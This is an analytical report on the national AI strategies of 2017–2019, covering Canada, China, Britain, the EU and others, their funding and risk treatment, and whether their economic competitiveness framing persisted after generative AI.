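# The national AI strategies of 2017–2019 and what followed: did their economic framing last?

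## The question, the countries and how to tell whether a framing lasted

In a national AI strategy, a government sets out what it wants from artificial intelligence and what it will do to get it. Most observers regard Canada's, published in 2017, as the first, and China followed the same year. Faveri and Bhasin (2026), in *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, count 49 countries with a strategy by the end of 2020, 68 by the end of 2022 and 95 by the end of 2025. The governments that published between 2017 and 2019, the first wave, were a fairly small group of technologically advanced states. They mostly presented AI as a source of growth, productivity and national standing that a country must not miss (the *competitiveness frame*).

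In November 2022 the US company OpenAI released ChatGPT, which introduced the wider public to *generative AI*, systems that produce text, images or code on request. *Frontier models* are the most capable general-purpose models of their time, so a frontier model of 2022 no longer counts as one by 2026. *Frontier risk* is severe harm that such a model could cause or enable, for instance a major cyberattack, help with a biological weapon, or loss of human control over the system.

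Many of the problems with generative AI are not frontier risks. The policy scholar Inga Ulnicane lists copyright, disinformation and discrimination among the urgent questions that followed ChatGPT's release. Taeihagh (2025), in *Governance of Generative AI*, adds hallucination (fluent statements that are false) and jailbreaking (prompts that bypass a model's safeguards). A government can pass laws on labelling synthetic video and do nothing about models that help people break into power grids. Whether governments responded to generative AI is therefore a separate question from whether they responded to frontier risk.

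The question is whether governments kept framing AI as a matter of economic competitiveness, and whether that framing limited what they did about the risks of frontier AI once those risks became a policy issue.

### Two simple answers

One possible explanation for why the economic framing lasted is path dependence. Governments had spent years treating AI as an industry to build. They had founded research institutes and put economics ministries in charge of AI, and by 2023 changing course would have been too difficult.

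The other answer is that generative AI reset the agenda, and there is decent evidence that it at least disrupted it. *Securing the Future of GenAI* (2024) reports that US federal legislators held more than a dozen hearings and introduced more than 50 AI-related bills within a year of ChatGPT's release. *Generative AI, generating crisis* (Cheung, 2025) found that Britain changed its approach to governing AI in response to a perceived crisis and talk of a threat to humanity. *Exploring known unknowns in the AI regulatory landscape*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses a hand-coded list of AI regulatory events worldwide from 2015 to 2025, in which the rate rose from 0.15 a month before ChatGPT to 1.00 a month after it.

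These figures measure attention better than they measure policy, because bills are easy to introduce and most never pass. The LessWrong post also found that the rise coincided with the most positive sustained press coverage AI had ever had, which fits poorly with the explanation that alarm drove the rules.

The timing is a problem too. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT, and Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, calls the story that ChatGPT blindsided negotiators good but incomplete. If there was a reset, it may also have been short. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) describes how talk of rapid innovation and geopolitical competition soon eclipsed the safety debate. An analysis in Lawfare finds the same turn in the international summits, which focused on safety in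 Britain in 2023 and Seoul in 2024 but on economic opportunity in Paris in 2025.

China fits neither answer well. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, argues that Chinese policy depends on how far ahead or behind the leadership thinks China is in technology. Just after ChatGPT's release, Chinese leaders felt behind, so they favoured economic stimulus and flexible regulation to help their companies catch up. When Chinese developers then did better than expected, the leadership grew confident and promised more AI law. If that is right, generative AI at first pushed Chinese policy toward growth, and both the early framing and the later choices may be effects of how far behind China's leaders felt.

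### The countries

This report examines whether the economic framing lasted in ten first-wave countries: Canada, Japan, China, France, Britain, Germany, South Korea, India, Singapore and the United States. It also includes the European Union, though it is not a country, because it makes the AI law that applies in France and Germany.

All ten countries had put their commitments in writing nearly three years or more before ChatGPT was released, so hindsight cannot have influenced the early texts. They also differ in ways that are relevant to the rival explanations. The United States and China have the leading developers, while the other eight rely mostly on models from those two. China has a single ruling party, Britain usually has a government with a parliamentary majority, and in the United States either chamber of Congress can block a bill. If early framing decided everything, these differences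 should not matter much.

The selection has two weaknesses. First, these are large or rich states, and their experience may not be typical of other countries. Zhumadilov's *How Governments Frame Artificial Intelligence* covers 86 countries and finds worries about sovereignty and foreign dependence concentrated among lower-income and middle-power states. The second weakness is worse: all ten countries began with some version of the same frame. None started in 2018 by treating advanced AI chiefly as a hazard, so the starting frame cannot by itself explain why the countries later differed.

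### What a frame is

The sociologist Erving Goffman wrote the classic work on frames, *Frame Analysis*, in 1974. Donald Schon and Martin Rein of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology later did much to bring the idea into policy studies. In *Frame-reflective policy discourse*, Rein and Schon (1991) wanted to explain why some policy disputes, such as those over nuclear arms or welfare, persist and are hardly affected by evidence. They argued that each side sees the matter through a frame that already combines facts, values, theories and interests, so the two sides disagree even about what the dispute is. In a later essay they described frames as stories about "what needs fixing and how it might be fixed".

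For AI policy, a *frame* can be understood as the way a policy text defines what the problem is, who gains or suffers, and what government should do.

Suppose a company in Paris trains a model that is unusually good at writing software. An official in the economics ministry sees an industry that France could win. This official thinks the company lacks chips and engineers, expects French exporters to gain, and wants the state to pay for a data centre. An official in the cybersecurity agency sees a hazard, because a model that writes good code can also find the holes in a hospital's network and put patients at risk. This official wants the state to examine the model before anyone releases it. If a test then shows that the model beats every rival at finding software flaws, the same result will delight the first official, appal the second and deepen their disagreement.

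Both officials can also contribute to one strategy, and governments do combine frames. Ulnicane (2022), in *Emerging technology for economic competitiveness or societal challenges?*, found that AI policy documents present the technology as both a source of growth and a solution to social problems, without addressing whether the two aims are compatible. A paragraph on safety in a strategy therefore proves very little unless we know how much weight it carries against the rest.

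Braun points out in *Between representation and narration* that scholars define frames in much the same way but use the concept very differently. Some treat a frame as a factor that explains what governments decide, while others treat it as a resource that people use deliberately to get what they already want. A science minister may write about national competitiveness because that language gets money from a finance ministry. In that case the frame reflects the minister's interests, and a study that credits it with causing the later budget has the causation backwards.

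### How policies stay put and how they change

Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, argues for a narrower meaning of "path dependence" than the common one, which is often little more than that history matters. In the narrower sense, each step along a path makes the next step in the same direction more likely, because switching to an alternative becomes harder. Pierson illustrates this with an urn that holds one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats. The first draw is equally likely to be red or black. If it is red, the urn then holds two red balls and one black, so the chance of red rises to 2/3, and after a second red it is 3/4. Once the urn holds a thousand balls, one more hardly changes the odds. The mixture settles at a proportion nobody could have predicted, and the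 earliest draws have the most influence on it. The result may not be a good one, since a forgone alternative might have been better in the long run.

Grants might create *path dependence* in AI policy, meaning that early choices make it harder to change course later. A grant funds an institute, whose graduates start companies, and the companies lobby for the next grant. But an economic framing can also last without path dependence. Governments want growth every year, so one that knew nothing of its earlier strategy might still choose the same framing in 2026. To show path dependence, one has to find a contract, budget line or lobby that dates from the early choice and made it harder to change course.

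When rules are hard to change directly, people often add new ones instead. In *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change*, Mahoney and Thelen distinguish *displacement*, in which new rules replace old ones, from *layering*, in which new rules go on top of or beside old ones that stay in force. In European pensions, for example, Social Democrats stopped conservatives from dismantling public schemes but could not stop them from adding voluntary private ones. Over the years, even small additions can change what the original rules do.

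Mahoney and Thelen also predict that when the existing rules leave officials little discretion, layering is likely if opponents have strong powers to block change, and displacement is likely if those powers are weak. Blocking power varies with the institution, even within one country. In the United States, Congress can hold up a statute for years, but a new president can replace a predecessor's executive order by signing a new one, so anything based on such an order is easy to displace.

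A scale from *Policy Paradigms, Social Learning, and the State* (Hall, 1993) helps to grade changes by size. Hall studied British economic policy between 1970 and 1989.

- **First-order change** alters only the setting of an instrument, as when the government moves an interest rate. Doubling an existing AI research grant would be a case.
- **Second-order change** brings in new instruments for the same goals. Britain introduced cash limits on public spending in 1976. A government that sets up a model-testing body *so that businesses will trust and buy AI* is doing this too.
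- **Third-order change** alters the ranking of the goals as well, as in Britain's move from Keynesian to monetarist policy. For AI, it would mean that preventing severe harm now comes before growth.

According to Hall, a series of smaller changes does not automatically add up to a third-order change, which is a change of goals. Goals usually change after a shift in who counts as an authority on the subject, often once the old approach has failed in ways its defenders cannot explain. Ten new programmes under the same economics ministry may therefore be weaker evidence of a change in goals than a single transfer of authority.

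Hall's cases don't establish when such shifts happen. Punctuated-equilibrium theory, which Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones developed from American cases, explains the timing by limits on attention. Governments can attend to only a few things at once, so specialists run most policy areas quietly for years, helped by a favourable public image. When that image changes, outsiders get involved and policy shifts abruptly. The nearest parallel to AI in Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006), in *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, is civilian nuclear power. A closed circle of specialists controlled nuclear policy while the public associated the technology with economic progress and technical expertise. Their control began to collapse when opponents raised images of danger and environmental damage.

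In their account of American crime policy, press coverage, public worry and congressional hearings all rose together in the late 1960s. Congress passed a major crime act in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. Attention later faded, but in this theory the institutions that a burst of attention creates tend to stay. The theory also allows for bursts that come to nothing, since opponents often weaken a reform after it reaches the agenda. For AI, we can check whether the bodies and duties that governments created in 2023 and 2024 outlasted the excitement.

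### Where to look

A government's words are the easiest evidence to collect, but also the weakest. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026), a review of research on AI sovereignty, concludes that policy texts are a more reliable guide to intentions than to implementation. The texts can also be too similar to distinguish one country from another. Faveri and Bhasin, for example, found ethical use of AI in 68 of the 74 national strategies they coded. Still, the texts show how a government was willing to rank its aims and defend that ranking in public.

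Actual spending is harder to fake than announced funding, but raw totals are misleading. A data centre costs far more than a team that tests models, so a government could take frontier risk very seriously and still spend most of its AI budget on computing. It is better to look at whether the testing team has enough staff and computing power for its job, and whether its funding survives a change of government.

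Legal duties specify what a developer must do and what happens if it refuses. How much a duty matters depends on which models it covers, when it takes effect and who enforces it. Some laws impose extra duties for models trained with more than a certain amount of computation, called a *compute threshold*, and if the threshold is high enough, those duties apply to no one.

The last place to look is the ministry or body in charge, though Hall would look there first. Many governments created an *AI safety institute*, a public body that tests advanced models and studies their risks, and some later renamed theirs. The Atlantic Council, a US think tank, reports that in 2025 Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute and its American counterpart the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It treats the new names as signs of a shift away from broad concerns about existential risk.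 That may be right, but the name alone does not show whether the work shrank, because the British institute's new focus, national-security risks from the most advanced models, is still part of frontier risk.

### Four possible outcomes

| Outcome | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|
| **Persistence** | Growth still ranks first. Ministers treat frontier risk, if they mention it, as a matter of public trust that helps sales. No public body tests frontier models for severe harms, and no law puts duties on their developers. |
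| **Layering** | The growth programmes keep their aims and budgets. Beside them stand new duties on developers, or a new testing body with its own staff, aimed at frontier risk. |
| **Reset** | Preventing severe harm outranks growth when the two conflict. The government drops or rewrites older programmes, and authority over AI moves to different officials. |
| **Reset later undone** | All the signs of a reset, followed by repeal of the duties, loss of money or powers, and the return of growth to first place. |

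A country may fit different rows for different kinds of evidence. If its speeches show a reset but its budget shows persistence, the budget and the law deserve more weight than the speeches.

Layering and reset are the hardest outcomes to tell apart, because a government reveals which goal it ranks higher only when its goals conflict. If a testing body objects to a model that the developer wants to release next week, for example, the government has to choose. Governments make few such choices in public. Where there is no public choice to examine, layering is the safer verdict, because reset is a stronger claim and needs stronger evidence.

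The same difficulty arises in judging reversals. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* describes President Biden's executive order of October 2023 as focused on safety, and reports that the next administration replaced it with one about "removing barriers to American leadership in AI". This suggests that Biden's order displaced the economic framing and that its repeal restored it. But *Securing the Future of GenAI* lists innovation and talent among the order's subjects, alongside safety and civil rights. If the growth programmes continued throughout, the order only added safety concerns to an existing competitiveness framing, and its repeal removed them.

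## 2017–2019: What the first strategies aimed at and paid for

Canada's strategy, which began the first wave, mostly paid for professors and their students. On 30 March 2017, the Department of Finance Canada announced C$125 million for research chairs, graduate training and cooperation among the country's main AI centres in Toronto–Waterloo, Montréal and Edmonton (*Growing Canada's Advantage in Artificial Intelligence*, 2017). The department chose the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a charity that funds science, to deliver the strategy. The stated aim was to make Canada a leading destination for companies that want to invest in AI.

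This grew out of a worry that AI researchers were leaving Canada. In March 2013 Google bought DNNresearch, a year-old company that the Toronto professor Geoffrey Hinton had founded with two graduate students, and US firms went on to hire professors and students away from Canada. The Logic's *Canada bet big on a national AI strategy* reports that university administrators and company executives then lobbied policymakers for AI money. According to the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, the reasoning in the 2017 budget was that AI work had to stay in Canada if Canadians were to benefit from it.

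The universities and firms were therefore lobbying before the strategy existed, which matters for any claim of path dependence. If they defended the programme in later years, they were partly pursuing an interest they already had, and without the strategy they would probably have asked for money under some other heading.

### 2017: roadmaps and market targets

Japan's government published its strategy a day after Canada's announcement. Its problem was coordinating three ministries (communications, science and economy) that each had their own AI research centre. In April 2016 Prime Minister Shinzo Abe promised a cross-ministry council that would produce research goals and an industrial roadmap within the fiscal year. In *Holding Second Joint Symposium on Next Generation Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2017), the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications called this council the government's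 "control tower" for AI research and its use in society. The council's listed members are a chair, an adviser, two committee chairs from the main business federation, two university presidents and the heads of five public research and funding bodies.

Japan's roadmap (Artificial Intelligence Technology Strategy Council, 2017) had three phases. Companies would use AI and data within their own sectors until about 2020. Use would then spread across sectors and new service industries would grow until about 2025 to 2030, after which the sectors would merge into a single "ecosystem". DataGovHub's *Japan AI Strategy* lists the council's four chosen fields: productivity, health and welfare, mobility, and information security. *Building an AI World* (Kung, 2020), a survey of national strategies published by CIFAR, records no funding for the Japanese strategy. However, the three research centres were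 already running, so the lack of a recorded figure does not mean Japan spent nothing.

China's State Council, the country's cabinet, issued its plan in July 2017. The plan had no budget either, but it set targets for the size of the Chinese AI market. *Global AI race* (2018), a post by Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach of HIIG, a Berlin internet-research institute, converts them to €18.7 billion by 2020 and €130 billion by 2030. China was to catch up with the leading countries by 2020 and lead the world by 2030. In December 2017 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology followed with a three-year action plan that included very precise technical targets, such as making the stabilisers on consumer drones accurate to 0.005 degrees by 2020. The government also started to build a $2.1 billion technology park in Beijing.

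The State Council wanted more than sales. It expected AI to help with an ageing population and environmental damage, and to preserve "social stability" by warning early of threats to public order. It also wanted civilian and military researchers to share their results. These aims gave it reasons to back AI even if sales never reached the target.

### 2018: public values, public money and a discussion paper

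In September 2017 the French prime minister, Édouard Philippe, asked Cédric Villani, a mathematician and member of parliament, to draft a strategy. Villani's team held hearings with 400 experts and proposed that France concentrate on health, transport, the environment, and defence and security, four fields in which the state could lead. On 29 March 2018 President Emmanuel Macron presented the government's plan at the Collège de France. He called AI a matter of moral responsibility and warned that technology could become a form of control instead of an instrument of freedom.

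Macron promised €1.5 billion during his term, most of it for research and industrial projects. INRIA, the national institute for computer science, would coordinate a network of four or five research institutes, and public researchers could spend half their time in private companies, up from a fifth. Macron left out much of Villani's social programme. According to HIIG, he mentioned only two of the four fields, health and transport, and did not take up the proposals for a public laboratory on the future of work or for trials of state-funded retraining. HIIG's post was written eight months after the speech, so the government still had time to do more. At the start, though, French leaders talked about public values but put most of the money into research and industry.

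Britain's plan began with a review of its AI industry, which the government commissioned from Wendy Hall, a computer scientist, and Jérôme Pesenti, a former vice president at IBM Watson. They published it in October 2017 as *Growing the Artificial Intelligence Industry in the UK*. Six months later, many of their 18 recommendations became the AI Sector Deal, a package that ministers agreed with companies and universities. The headline £950 million combines money from government, academia and industry, so it cannot be compared directly with the French sum. Dutton (2018), in the first edition of *Building an AI World*, counts more than £300 million in private investment. The deal also created research fellowships, a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, and an AI Council to advise ministers. The business and digital ministries ran it through a joint Office for Artificial Intelligence.

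South Korea's 2018 research and development strategy aimed to make the country a major AI power by 2022 and catch up with the United States and China. The government set aside ₩2.2 trillion (nearly US$2 billion), the largest budget in Dutton's survey. It planned to open new centres and graduate programmes (five or six of each), train 5,000 specialists, develop AI chips, and run large projects in defence, medicine and public safety.

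India's strategy was the most socially minded of the first wave, but it had no money attached, so in 2018 it was still only a proposal. NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, published it as a discussion paper that June under the slogan "AI for All". Its aim was growth together with social inclusion, and it picked health, education, agriculture, mobility and cities as the fields where AI should help. It proposed two tiers of research centres, a national marketplace for AI, and data sets suited to Indian conditions.

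Germany's government promised in November 2018 to safeguard the country's competitiveness and to develop AI for the good of society. It put €500 million into the 2019 federal budget and intended to reach €3 billion by 2025. It also planned at least 100 new professorships and at least 12 research centres and application hubs. The ministries for research, the economy and labour shared the lead. The labour ministry's involvement probably explains measures that few other governments had, such as an observatory for AI's effects on work and stronger rights for works councils, the elected bodies that represent employees in companies.

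The European Commission warned in a 2018 policy paper that "European industry cannot miss the train", and noted that private investment in AI lagged behind Asia and North America. A Coordinated Plan with the member states followed in December. Planned spending included at least €1 billion a year for AI research and at least €4.9 billion for start-ups, test sites, training, data tools and other purposes. The plan also encouraged every member state to adopt a national strategy by mid-2019. European strategies are weak evidence that many governments reached the same view independently, because the Commission had asked for them and supplied a template.

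### 2019: America's late start

The United States, home to the leading developers, had no strategy for most of the first wave. Dutton left it out of the 2018 count because federal agencies funded AI research and removed regulatory barriers without an overall plan. President Donald Trump set one out on 11 February 2019 in Executive Order 13859, "Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". The order directed agencies that fund research to treat AI as a priority, and called for fewer regulatory barriers and for apprenticeships and training. A committee of the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the federal government, took charge.

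Trump's order contained no new money, but HIIG cites unclassified Pentagon spending of $7.4 billion on AI, big data and cloud computing. That is about twice the French, South Korean and Canadian sums combined, though including cloud computing inflates it. The budget attached to a strategy is therefore a poor measure of how much a government spends on AI. The Pentagon's spending also shows how far "national standing" could extend beyond trade. The day after the order, the Defense Department released a summary of its own AI strategy and warned in it that failure to adopt AI would weaken alliances and reduce access to markets.

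Finland's final strategy of June 2019 aimed for Finland to lead in applying AI rather than inventing it, and specified €266 million for this. The United Arab Emirates wanted to use AI mainly to improve its own government's work. Singapore had already set up AI Singapore, a programme with S$150 million over five years to train engineers, help companies try out AI, and fund research, including on AI safety. Singapore then published a full national strategy in November 2019, and South Korea published a broader one in December.

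The table lists the aims and funding of the first-wave plans, mostly as Kung records them. For Singapore and South Korea, it lists the earlier programmes.

| | Published | Stated aim | Money named | Main instruments | In charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Canada** | March 2017 | A stronger international profile in AI research and training | C$125 million | Research chairs, three centres | CIFAR, with finance ministry money |
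| **Japan** | March 2017 | Industrial use of AI in fields tied to social problems | None | Roadmap, existing research centres | Council of three ministries |
| **Singapore** | 2017 | Social and economic impact, a place on the AI map | S$150 million over five years | Apprenticeships, trials with companies | AI Singapore |
| **China** | July 2017 | World leadership by 2030 | None, but market targets | Research megaprojects, industrial parks | State Council |
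| **France** | March 2018 | A stronger AI sector, open public data, rules for AI | €1.5 billion over five years | Research institutes, start-up funding | President, with INRIA for research |
| **Britain** | April 2018 | A global centre for AI | £950 million, public and private | Fellowships, investment funds, data trusts | Office for Artificial Intelligence |
| **South Korea** | 2018 | To catch up with the US and China by 2022 | ₩2.2 trillion | Research centres, graduate programmes, chips | Ministry of Science and ICT |
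| **India** | June 2018 | Growth and social inclusion | None | Proposed research centres, AI marketplace | NITI Aayog |
| **Germany** | November 2018 | Competitiveness, and AI for the good of society | €500 million for 2019, €3 billion intended by 2025 | Professorships, research centres, retraining | Three ministries |
| **EU** | December 2018 | World leadership in advanced, ethical and secure AI | At least €1 billion a year for research, €4.9 billion for the rest | Research networks, innovation hubs, test sites | Commission with member states |
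| **United States** | February 2019 | Continued American leadership | No new money | Research priority, fewer barriers | White House science council |

All these governments wanted growth or standing, but they would have judged success differently. Canada could count the researchers who stayed, China had to track the size of its AI market, and an Indian official who took "AI for All" seriously would have asked whether small farmers were better off. Later evidence that a country "kept its economic framing" can therefore mean different things. Canada could keep its framing by renewing some professors' grants, which would do little to stop it from also passing a law on dangerous models.

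### Where governments were specific

CIFAR's two surveys allow a rough comparison across more countries. Both sort policies into eight areas: research, talent, skills and the future of work, industrial policy, ethics, data and digital infrastructure, AI in government, and inclusion. Dutton used the funding and attention each area received to judge which mattered most in each of 18 strategies as of November 2018. Industrial policy came first in eight of them and research in seven. Inclusion came last overall, just behind the future of work. Only nine of the strategies had full funding when governments first announced them; the other nine were guiding documents that set objectives for later.

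Kung's second edition, which covered 28 strategies as of January 2020, instead scored each policy area in each strategy on how specific the measures were. An area scored 1 for being recognised as important and nothing more, 2 or 3 for broad goals or plans to draw up measures, and 4 or 5 for definite measures, perhaps with funding. Data and digital infrastructure, talent and industrial policy had the most specific measures, while AI in government and inclusion had the fewest.

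The surveys measured different things but agree on inclusion, which strengthens the finding. Many governments promised that AI would benefit everyone, but few wrote down how. The surveys are just as consistent on industrial policy. Most of the strategies offered support that companies or universities could apply for, but they usually addressed discrimination only with a statement of principle.

The surveys have limitations. CIFAR ran the Canadian strategy that it was comparing with the others, although neither survey ranks countries by quality. A high score for specificity is also weak evidence of funding, since a detailed plan can have no budget. Although Kung's cut-off date was January 2020, the profiles of Singapore and South Korea cover their earlier programmes and omit their strategies of late 2019. This may exaggerate Kung's contrast between older strategies centred on research and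 newer ones that touch on nearly everything. Severe harm was not one of the eight areas, so the surveys could not have recorded much about it, however much governments had written on the subject.

### An old frame with a newer one beside it

Ulnicane traces the competitiveness frame to the 1950s and 1960s, when technology policy became a field of its own and governments tied it to growth and productivity. Fear of falling behind has driven it ever since. The United States spent heavily on technology after Soviet successes in space in the late 1950s, and again in the 1980s, when Japan seemed to be overtaking it. European officials created common technology programmes because they worried about the United States, then Japan, and lately China. The economist Paul Krugman objected in 1994 that countries do not compete as companies do, because one country's technical progress can make others richer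 too, but his objection had little visible effect on AI policy.

A second frame gained ground in the early 2000s. In this frame, governments should direct technology at problems such as climate change, disease and poverty, and technology can do damage as well as good. In the 49 European and American documents from 2016 to 2018 that Ulnicane studied, the newer frame supplements the older one. For example, European Commission officials said in one paper that AI was helping to treat chronic diseases and fight climate change, but also worried about falling behind.

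The two aims can conflict. If a ministry can fund only one medical AI project, it may have to choose between a tool for private hospitals abroad, which would earn export income, and a tool for poor rural clinics, which would reach people who cannot pay for it. A strategy that promises both growth and better health does not help the ministry choose. Ulnicane also objects that policymakers treated social problems as though a technical fix would be enough. British ministers listed AI itself as one of the country's four "Grand Challenges", alongside an ageing society, which in Ulnicane's view made the challenge resemble ordinary support for an industry.

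Ulnicane's sample includes consultancies and think tanks as well as governments, but nothing from Asia. Japan is a partial exception to the charge about technical fixes. Its Cabinet Office wrote in the AI Strategy 2019 that technologies such as AI could not solve the problem of an ageing and shrinking population, and that social arrangements would have to change along with the technology.

Most of the documents treated regulation as a burden that could reduce competitiveness, but the Commission presented a solid ethical and legal framework as a condition of European success and as something that set Europe apart from its rivals. Because concern for competitiveness could support either position, the EU's later laws would have been hard to predict just from knowing that a strategy put growth first.

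### A common story with national endings

*Talking AI into Being* (Bareis and Katzenbach, 2021) examines the official strategy papers of China, the United States, France and Germany from 2016 to 2020 and finds nearly the same story in all four. Leaders first present AI as inevitable, either as a complete break with history or as the next in a line of industrial revolutions. They then argue that international competition makes AI necessary because, in the words of the German government's high-tech strategy, "the fast beat the slow". Finally, they stress how uncertain the future is and present themselves as the people to steer it. Bareis and Katzenbach point out that the last step fits badly with the first, because leaders can do little to steer something inevitable.

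Each government described a different future with AI. Chinese leaders envisioned social order through constant monitoring and prediction, while the Trump administration envisioned a future centered on free enterprise and the American worker. French leaders spoke of human progress, and German leaders wanted better manufacturing within the values of the constitution.

Bareis and Katzenbach also argue that such stories help bring about the futures they describe. For example, a minister promises leadership in AI, and the promise attracts money, researchers and companies. Soon the government must deliver on it or lose face. They suggest this creates path dependence and might even lock a country into that course.

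This mechanism is plausible, but their evidence does not test it. They studied how governments argued and mostly set aside what was funded or enacted. They also count Villani's report as part of the French strategy, although they had earlier written for HIIG that Macron left much of it unfunded.

The American case suggests that a government's framing of AI can change quickly. In late 2016 the Obama administration published three reports on AI that dealt at length with fairness, safety, jobs and international cooperation. At the Trump White House's May 2018 summit on AI for American industry, officials did not mention ethics or privacy. But competitiveness remained a theme after the change of president. Obama's officials had already praised AI for "increasing US national competitiveness", and American governments had been talking about technology in this way since the late 1950s.

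## 2017–2019: How the first strategies treated risk

Most of the first strategies discussed risk at some length, including biased algorithms, privacy, lost jobs, and who should answer for a machine's mistakes. They gave much less space to severe harm from highly capable systems. An American report of 2016 and a British one of 2018 considered that possibility directly, and both advised against letting it drive policy.

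### China's deadlines

China's plan of July 2017 is the best evidence against the claim, because in part II.3 the State Council set deadlines for rules alongside its deadlines for industry. In part I, it listed disruption to employment, violations of privacy, and challenges to law and international relations as risks, and promised to “minimize risk, and ensure the safe, reliable, and controllable development of AI”. The quotation is from DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), by a group of China specialists.

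| By | Size of the core AI industry | Rules and supervision |
|---|---|---|
| **2020** | Over 150 billion yuan | First ethical norms, policies and regulations, in some areas |
| **2025** | Over 400 billion yuan | First AI laws, and the ability to assess and control AI security |
| **2030** | Over 1 trillion yuan | More comprehensive laws, norms and policies |

In Part V of its plan, the State Council called for research on civil and criminal liability, a way of tracing who is responsible for what an AI system does, and early safety rules for self-driving cars and service robots (V.1). It also wanted officials to supervise algorithms from design to use, with a shared test platform and security certification (V.4). The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so this testing and certification could cover dangerous behaviour, weak defences against hackers, or threats to the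 state.

China thus planned to have by 2025 something like the testing capacity that Western governments began to build in 2023. But the State Council was concerned with different harms, and its stated priorities were employment in the near term and social ethics in the long term (V.4). The closest it came to mentioning loss of control was the phrase "robot alienation", which it listed without explanation among the international problems that need more study (V.1).

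The rules were also partly meant to support growth. The heading of V.1 is about laws and norms that "promote the development of AI", and the rules for cars and robots would clear the way for rapid use. The regulatory deadlines were also much easier to meet than the industrial ones, because almost any document could count as a first ethical norm in some area, while statistics would show whether an industry had passed 400 billion yuan. China Daily's *New principles in place for future AI growth* reported that a government committee of experts issued eight principles for "responsible AI" in June 2019, which alone arguably met the regulatory target for 2020.

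The plan's biggest omission is the risk posed by the state. The State Council named privacy violations as a danger, but in the same part of the plan it anticipated systems that “grasp group cognition and psychological changes in a timely manner” to keep society stable.

China wanted to lead in AI ethics as well as in technology. According to *The Chinese approach to artificial intelligence* (Roberts, Cowls and colleagues, 2020), one of the plan's aims was for China to become the driving force in defining ethical norms and standards for AI.

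### Trust as a condition of growth

Other governments named many of the same problems without a comparable timetable. Villani's report to the French government had a part on ethics, which proposed auditing algorithms and creating a national ethics committee. NITI Aayog's paper had a chapter on ethics, privacy and security, and proposed ethics councils at India's planned research centres. German ministers wanted "AI made in Germany" to become a recognised mark of quality, which made ethics a selling point.

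Singapore's data protection regulator published a voluntary framework in January 2019. Companies that follow it weigh the likelihood and severity of harm, then decide how closely a person should supervise the AI system. This is real risk assessment, but of harm to the individuals a company makes decisions about, such as customers it turns away.

Even President Trump, whose order of February 2019 was meant to reduce barriers to innovation, called in section 1(d) for public trust in AI and the protection of civil liberties and privacy, so that the country could realise the technology's full potential.

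The British texts show most clearly how ethics came to serve growth. In April 2018, after hearing 57 witnesses, a committee of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of Parliament, published *AI in the UK* (2018). A parliamentary notice, *UK can lead the way on ethical AI, says Lords Committee* (2018), gives the main conclusion: AI could greatly help the economy, and the best way to achieve this is to put ethics at the centre of AI development. Ministers replied two months later, in *Government response to House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Select Committee’s Report* (2018), that regulation must both win public trust and allow innovation, and that achieving both was central to “creating a market that can lead on global adoption” (paragraph 106).

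The Royal Free, a London hospital trust, caused a public controversy by sharing patient records with the AI company DeepMind. The Lords warned that another such controversy could stifle innovation and deprive the health service of the benefits of AI (paragraph 300). On this reasoning, protecting privacy helps the industry, because patients who distrust the system object to sharing their records, which leaves developers short of data and hospitals without the tools.

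But the two aims can also conflict, as they did over transparency. The Lords considered it unacceptable to deploy a system that substantially affects someone's life unless it could fully explain its decisions. They accepted that this might delay some uses of deep neural networks (paragraph 105). Ministers did not accept the delay. They replied that transparency was important, but that too much emphasis on it could deter development and had to be balanced against AI's benefits (paragraph 25).

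I think the argument from trust has a more basic weakness for frontier risk, because it works only for harms that make customers hold back. A bank whose software treats applicants unfairly has a reason to fix it, since they may complain or go elsewhere. But when a criminal uses a model to attack a hospital, the victims are not the developer's customers, and those customers may be happy with the model.

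A defender of the argument could answer that one disaster would destroy trust in the whole industry. Bristows, a law firm, similarly told the Lords that strict regulation of aviation reassures the public about an inherently risky activity (paragraph 379). Concern for trust could therefore have justified strict safety rules, but in 2018 British ministers agreed with the Lords that “blanket AI-specific regulation” would be inappropriate (paragraph 103 of their response).

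### Shared principles, few duties

By 2019 governments were starting to describe AI risk in the same terms. On 8 April 2019, after more than 500 comments on a draft, the European Commission's independent High-Level Expert Group on AI presented guidelines under which trustworthy AI should be lawful, ethical and robust (European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019)). The requirements include human oversight, and SCL's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) quotes the group as wanting algorithms to be “secure, reliable and robust”.

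The guidelines created no legal duties. Developers could adopt them and work through a list of questions about their own systems, but no authority checked the answers. The word “lawful” referred to existing laws, such as those on data protection.

The OECD's members followed on 22 May with the *OECD’s Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which has five principles for AI and five recommendations to governments. Its preamble mentions inequality, changes in the labour market, democracy, privacy and digital security. Forty-two countries signed, including the United States but not China, according to Agence Europe's *OECD adopts recommendation on ethical dimension of artificial intelligence*. A month later, the leaders of the G20, which includes China, welcomed a set of principles drawn from the OECD text.

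This text was not legally binding either. The OECD gave a fair reason not to dismiss it, pointing out that the organisation's non-binding principles in other fields had strongly influenced international standards and national laws. Still, any duty on a developer would have to come from a later law. A possible route to such a law opened that same month, when the foreign ministers of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, agreed to study whether a legal framework for AI was feasible (Ó Fathaigh, 2019, *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*).

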